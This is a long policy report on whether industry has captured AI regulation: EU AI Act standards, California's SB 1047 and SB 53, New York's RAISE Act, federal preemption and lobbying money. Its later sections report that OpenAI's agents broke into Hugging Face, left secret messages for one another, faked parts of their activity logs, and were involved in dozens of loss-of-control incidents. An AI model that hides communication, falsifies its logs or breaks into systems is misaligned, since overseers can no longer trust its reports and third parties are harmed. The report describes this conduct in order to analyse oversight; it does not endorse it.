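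EU law guarantees a place, but no vote, to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its yearly grants averaged €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants have to cover their work on every kind of standard. Experts typically pay for their own travel, and a participant from another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents had taken nine months.

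These organisations have some influence. The small business organisation convenes the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a group that tries to broaden participation. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a member country with a stake in the matter can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national body. But by then the committee has already settled on a draft.

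### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, or whom others described as taking part, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society, which leaves 29 in other categories. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, and more than half were European.

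The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. The figure of 55 per cent for industry includes consultants, while corporations alone made up 38 per cent. Nobody outside the consultancies knows how many of the consultants were working for technology companies.

The Commission cites a different survey, a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on participation sent to members in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Both results could be right if many of the independents were consultants, but the public cannot access the questionnaire's results. In January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority.

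The Commission admits it has no official figures. The membership list it can see gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. This is a serious gap because the Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on whether the right interests are represented, but it cannot check those reports against a list of the experts' employers.

Even a full list of members would not show who writes the standards. An official estimated that about twenty people in one national committee kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. With so few people involved, a company that can pay two employees to attend every meeting has more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

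### The quality management standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal. It covers the procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems.

According to an expert who worked on both JTC 21 and the international committee, large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had a reason to want this, since it could have used one system everywhere. The Commission also prefers European standards to be compatible with international ones.

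But ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a provider could halve the number of applicants its program wrongly rejects, but would lose a large contract by doing so. The change reduces risk under the Act, but the ISO definition would let the provider set the lost contract against the benefit to applicants. The expert said this would let companies inappropriately weigh profit against human rights.

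The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and replace whatever didn't fit the Act. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The public enquiry on the quality management draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. In Germany it ran until April 2026, and DIN (2026) listed the draft at prices starting from €149.80. The national bodies approved the standard in June. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements to protect consumers.

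According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the reference to the standard, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request. The Commission had wanted the whole set of standards in 2025. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping were still unpublished when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard's publication in July.

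### Late standards, later duties

The digital omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems partly because the standards were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that big technology companies had slowed JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work in the international committee where they were stronger. A company might also hope that late standards would delay the law. The omnibus's fixed dates remove that incentive, unless companies expect another postponement.

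Smaller companies have more to lose from delay, because they are less able to work out what the Act requires without a standard. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimate that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI, so the estimate isn't neutral, but it is plausible. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, which gives companies more than 13 months to put EN 18286 into practice. They will have less than a year for any standard that appears after early December 2026.

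Kilian and colleagues also complain of unequal influence on the committees, and expect the yearly cost of following the standards to become a barrier to entry for start-ups. The omnibus reduced this problem for quality management by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified system, which the original Act had allowed only for the very smallest.

### The case for letting companies write standards

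Companies know things about their systems that officials don't. The Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups to standard-setting, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of the system, accepts that a law containing all the technical details would be even more complex.

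This is a good argument for letting companies help decide how to measure bias, but a much weaker one for letting them help decide how much bias to allow, since they have no special knowledge of that and have money at stake in the answer.

The second defence is that standard-setters work by consensus, so no company can outvote the rest. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 supports this, because some of the world's richest companies did not get the result they wanted. But consensus is less of a safeguard if one employer can have staff in several delegations, and it lets a determined minority hold up the work.

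The last safeguard is the Commission's power to reject a standard. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 in advance and criticised JTC 21's drafts, but it approved EN 18286 and is not known to have refused any finished JTC 21 standard. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, which helps them catch problems early. They may not interfere with the technical content as long as it fits the law, and many kinds of content could satisfy a phrase like "acceptable risk".

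After a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined this oversight. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of the standards was meaningful, but she urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it has not decided whether the same applies to minutes and participant lists.

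The Commission could also write the rules itself, as "common specifications". The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw recommend this for politically contested subjects, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do this, though it would reconsider if JTC 21 delivered a deficient standard. Common specifications would make an accountable institution responsible for the political choices, but lobbying would continue, as the history of the code of practice shows.

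### What this has to do with frontier models

JTC 21's standards mostly do not apply to frontier models. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, while the code of practice covers the duties on general-purpose models. A frontier developer would need EN 18286 if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model. The standards may also affect it indirectly, when customers who build high-risk systems ask for information about the underlying model.

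This could change, because the Act lets developers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. The code would probably be the starting point for such a standard. If the Commission asked JTC 21 to write the standard, frontier developers could help draft it as committee members, whereas they could only lobby the code's chairs.

### Testing for capture

EN 18286 doesn't look like capture. Large companies sought a standard that fitted the Act badly, and the Commission and other experts stopped them. Companies may have won smaller concessions in the text, but outsiders can't trace a sentence to the company that proposed it because the minutes and contributions are secret. This secrecy makes it very hard to answer the third question in the three-part test, whether industry influence caused the outcome, for any JTC 21 standard.

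The delay is a stronger candidate for regulatory capture. It postponed protections in the Act, and the push for ISO/IEC 42001 caused part of it. But the only evidence that anyone wanted the delay is the suspicion of a few insiders. Governments that had not appointed their authorities were also to blame.

Shrishak thinks the industry won its most important victory earlier, by convincing legislators that discrimination by AI was a technical problem. If so, the capture happened when legislators decided to use standards at all. But the EU had used the same method for almost forty years, so habit explains that decision at least as well. The argument for capture would be more convincing if lawmakers had considered writing limits on bias into the Act and dropped them after companies objected.

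The standard on risk management will be a better test than EN 18286, because it has to deal with acceptable risk directly. If an early draft set limits on harm and the final version left them to each provider, it would be worth finding out who asked for the change.

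## State laws built on companies' own safety rules: California and New York

California and New York let each frontier developer write its own safety rules and then require it to follow them, whereas a European standards committee has to agree on one text for a whole industry. California's law is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December and amended in March 2026. Each law is milder than a bill its state's legislature had already passed.

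### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. They would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours among the other duties. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones.

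An early version of the bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Google also opposed the bill. Meta objected that a developer of open models might be held responsible for what other people did with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill in the name of start-ups.

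In a letter that July, Anthropic asked Wiener to amend the bill by dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and stopping the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. In August Wiener removed the agency, largely limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and credited Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

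Anthropic's letter, the amendment that followed it and the sponsor's acknowledgement are unusually good evidence that the company influenced the bill. But Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California had written to him opposing the bill and calling its concerns "hypothetical".

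Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it was too narrow, does not fit well with his later decision to sign SB 53. That law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### What SB 53 lost before it passed

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based partly on its recommendations. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary promises about safety testing. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

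The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch". SB 53 itself was stricter before September 2025, when it went through several changes listed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and certain kinds of incident now counted only if they caused harm. Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers. Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

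Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, writes that the late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a faked safety test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The industry was again divided. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to accept a developer's commitments under federal or European arrangements in place of separate state duties. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said the law would put start-ups at a disadvantage, although its main duties do not apply to companies below the revenue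 threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step.

OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the emergency office can accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of the state's. A company that already reports to the federal government would then not have to report twice, and the public would lose nothing if the federal standard is as good.

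### OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode, a small non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, was one of SB 53's three sponsoring organisations. In August 2025, in the bill's last weeks, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to at least six other non-profits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

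OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode said Musk was not funding it. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

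Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money and Musk, but not very well for the request about SB 53, which was not part of the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. Encode kept campaigning despite the subpoenas, and the bill passed. The subpoenas put pressure on the bill's supporters, but nobody has connected them to any change in the bill's text.

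### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill originally had the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. The RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That September, the San Francisco Public Press wrote that the New York bill might have withstood the AI companies' lobbying better than California's.

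Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced much of the bill with California's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that the heavier duties now apply to developers based on their revenue. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also created an office for the law in its Department of Financial Services, which the law firm Davis Polk says will share enforcement with the attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

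| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Same as SB 53 |
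| Safety document | Write and follow a protocol | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a protocol | Publish and follow a framework |
| Separate duty to prevent catastrophe | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
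| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these versions gave victims a new right to sue, so enforcement was left to the state. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

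The switch to a revenue threshold spares the well-funded challenger that established developers have most reason to fear. Stigler's theory predicts the opposite. If industry captured these laws, it was corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation rather than use it to keep competitors out.

### A promise the company can rewrite

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer decides how to test for such risks, which results would be alarming, and how it will respond to them. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one that covers the required subjects.

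OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how much this leaves to the company. The April 2025 version tracks three main dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI used to track persuasion too, but moved it to its ordinary usage policies. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "critical" threshold if it could create new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the level in California's law.

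The same version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under SB 53, a developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

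A company that writes its own safety rules can also interpret them. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act by itself for long periods. A regulator that had written the rule could have said what it meant, but here the company accused of breaking the rule had written it.

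The law may even encourage vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every model before release, and another promises to "consider" outside testing. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less next time. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by publishing a separate document for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central pledge, to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company said that stopping would not help if its competitors continued.

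Frameworks do sometimes hold a company back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after the model reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. A threshold a company chooses for itself is still useful if the company acts on it, but nobody outside the company can require it to keep the threshold where it is.

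### Who writes and pays for the tests

A threshold only matters if a test can show when a model has crossed it. Developers design many of these tests themselves and sometimes pay for tests that others design.

The best-known dispute over such funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness. It said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material. Epoch was also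 preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that promise, and later models solved nearly all the problems. But outsiders had to trust the original result, because the company that announced the score had also paid for the test and held the answers. If a safety test were arranged the same way, the developer would want a low score for dangerous abilities, and could get one by not trying hard to bring them out.

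Evaluators who take no money from a developer still need access to its models and records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

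Their report was still damaging. It described agents that left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The limits affected the report's coverage of OpenAI's management, the subject that mattered most for deciding whether the company had been negligent. SB 1047's auditors would have had a legal mandate to check whether a developer followed its protocol, though the developer would still have hired and paid them.

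### Safety language as a defence against oversight

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, 2025) argues that technologies companies present as protective can also help them resist regulation. A company may use encryption or synthetic data to place its activities outside existing privacy law. It may also publish evaluations and benchmarks that shift lawmakers' attention to voluntary standards the industry controls. By the time a legislature acts, "safety" has come to mean what the company's methods measure, and those methods are the obvious ones to copy.

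SB 53 fits the second part of this argument closely. Legislators made compulsory the frameworks that developers had been writing voluntarily, and left their content to the developers. Yew and Judge describe how safety practices can benefit a company, but that doesn't establish why a particular company adopted them. Anthropic's researchers may sincerely want to know whether a model can help build a weapon, even if its lobbyists use their tests to argue against other rules.

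The main reply is that nobody else knew how to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that premature rules may entrench bad methods, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 deals with this dilemma by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design the safeguards and publish their evidence, while governments check it. They call the law a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, which is a reason to read the argument carefully but not to reject it.

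The argument justifies flexible frameworks, since a legislature that had fixed a detailed cybersecurity test in 2024 would probably have chosen the wrong one. But it does not justify leaving out audits, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised without knowing how to write a better promise. SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies, with very little verification. A first step also has to be followed by a second, which depends partly on whether the federal government succeeds in overriding state laws.

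### SB 53's first year

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have published frameworks and reports on new models under it, but the public can see little of what the state receives. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's emergency office (Cal OES) will publish only a yearly summary without company names. Summaries of risks from internal models are also confidential. Developers normally send these every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

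The first big test of SB 53 was the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model is reportable only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

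By contrast, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Act did make the incident reportable, although other lawyers think it does not cover internal tests. Wiener believes SB 1047 would also have covered the incident. He is defending his own bill, but its definition of a safety incident did include a model acting autonomously in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

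California then used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and said his department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents of lost control to the public and later acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI,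 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

If the allegation is right, a subpoena uncovered more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. The complaint also repeats OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A duty to report is of little use when the developer has not noticed the incident. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026.

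In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law that would require monitoring of models during training and testing, and tighter security throughout development. It did so less than two weeks after the Assembly hearing on the attack, when it had strong reasons to look responsible. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Fortune that large companies could absorb the costs of such requirements more easily than their competitors, though the revenue threshold would still exempt the smallest. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

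### Capture in the late amendments

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act were probably both better overall than no law. The veto of SB 1047 and the cuts to the other two bills are more plausible examples of regulatory capture.

The veto blocked protections against harms that the legislature had voted to prevent, and most of the industry had asked for the veto. It is unclear why Newsom vetoed the bill. He governs the state where most of these companies are based, and a governor may fear driving them away without any prompting. The members of Congress who opposed the bill made the veto easier to defend politically, and some of them still prefer a federal law on principle.

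In SB 53, the narrower definition of an incident is the clearest departure from a stated public interest, because timely reporting was one of the law's declared aims and the first major incident under the law was not reported to the state. The earlier wording might not have covered the attack either, but limiting reports to actual injuries defeats much of the purpose of a warning system. The companies are on record opposing stricter duties, but it is not publicly known who requested this change. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, and Wiener had strong reason to accept what that office wanted because he had already lost one bill to a veto.

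New York followed the same course, with a governor demanding cuts to a bill that the legislature had already passed. Hochul could fairly say that matching California gave companies the benefit of one set of rules instead of two. But this did not require cutting the penalties by 90 per cent, since companies can follow the same rules in both states even if the fines differ. Industry pressure on the two governors would explain the pattern, but so would their own ambition, if they wanted credit for regulating AI without frightening investors. Corrosive capture is plausible in both states, but proving it would require the correspondence between the companies and the governors' offices from the weeks before each set of amendments.

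## Federal preemption of state laws, lobbying and election money in the United States

Companies that dislike the safety laws in California and New York can also ask the federal government to override them. If Congress did so without replacing those laws, developers would escape duties that elected legislatures had imposed. That would be corrosive capture if it happened because of the companies' influence. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to override state laws, and President Trump then sought the same thing by executive order. In 2026 members of both parties drafted bills to replace state laws with federal ones, while AI companies and their investors increased their lobbying budgets and paid for rival campaigns in the midterm elections.

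### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal rules in their place. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to free developers from state AI laws, and several of the largest technology companies lobbied for the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in the New York Times.

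Many Republicans also disliked the moratorium, partly because their own states had laws to protect. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The count overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he could no longer save it.

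Four months later, Republican lawmakers were again circulating similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed. The news site NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order sought to pressure states instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

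The White House also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill he had proposed. Fiefia publicly defied the administration for months, criticised the technology money spent in his own election, and won a seat in the state Senate.

### Bills that would replace state laws

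The next proposal offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

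Much of that version resembles California's SB 53. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it uses the same revenue threshold and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. But the draft also provides for outside audits, which SB 53 does not, and for fines of up to $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer that ignored its duties for a month could owe $30 million under the draft.

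Safety groups criticised the draft anyway. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill gave too little protection to justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry and labour groups also opposed the bill, but called it the best chance yet of significant federal action.

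Senate negotiators were considering stricter rules by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge these decisions in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. John Thune, the Republican leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had not settled who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess.

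| Measure | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in exchange | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Published frameworks, audits, daily fines | Not passed |
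| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block models | Not passed |

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, when unpassed bills must start again. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard but that state laws will still vary.

### The case for a single national rule

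Some good arguments for preemption have nothing to do with developers' profits. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it for the whole country, including people who can't vote in that state. The federal government also has intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state has. And if fifty states wrote different rules, a small developer would find it harder than Google to follow them all.

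However, the cost of having different state rules depends on how they differ. For most safety incidents, a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline also meets California's longer one. Since New York copied most of California's text, frontier developers do not yet face much of a patchwork. State laws on hiring software or children's chatbots vary more, but the Great American AI Act would not preempt state laws on the use of AI. That limit is defensible, because a state has a better claim to govern what happens to its own residents than how a company trains a model. But the differences among these laws probably cost businesses the most, and the bill would leave them in place.

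Whether preemption serves the public depends mainly on what replaces the state laws. The moratorium would have removed protections without replacing them. The Senate draft's power to block a model goes further than anything California or New York enacted, and someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes could reasonably accept losing those states' laws in exchange for it. The remaining objection is that Congress is slow, and if a new danger appeared in 2027, a state could not respond by regulating development until the three-year preemption period ended.

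### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

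These sums are small beside those of older technology companies. Meta reported more than $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and Google more than $10 million. But a company's total covers every subject it lobbies on, including privacy, antitrust and children's safety for Meta, and chip exports to China for Nvidia. Federal disclosure forms list the subjects but don't divide the money among them, so they don't show how much any company spent on preemption. The forms also leave out state lobbying and election spending.

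Groups favouring more AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million by June and groups favouring less had spent $22 million, according to a count of AI-related election spending by the publication Transformer (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Steinhauser's statement to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability" is therefore wrong about election money.

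### Two rival networks

Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

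Reports of how much money the network has raised vary. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later the research group OpenSecrets put the total above $75 million based on federal filings, according to an NPR story published by WYSU (2026). Part of the difference may be money in affiliates that do not report to the federal election regulator, such as the network's non-profit arm.

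Leading the Future spends through one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, neither of which has AI in its name. A voter who looked up American Mission's own donors would learn very little about who funds it, because it raised only $250,000 itself and spent $16.3 million, according to a database by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on the technology industry. Much of the difference came from Leading the Future, which transferred $10 million to each super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

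The advertisements can be just as uninformative. Before a Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad's only reference to AI was that he supported investment in technology to defeat China. Gober won the nomination.

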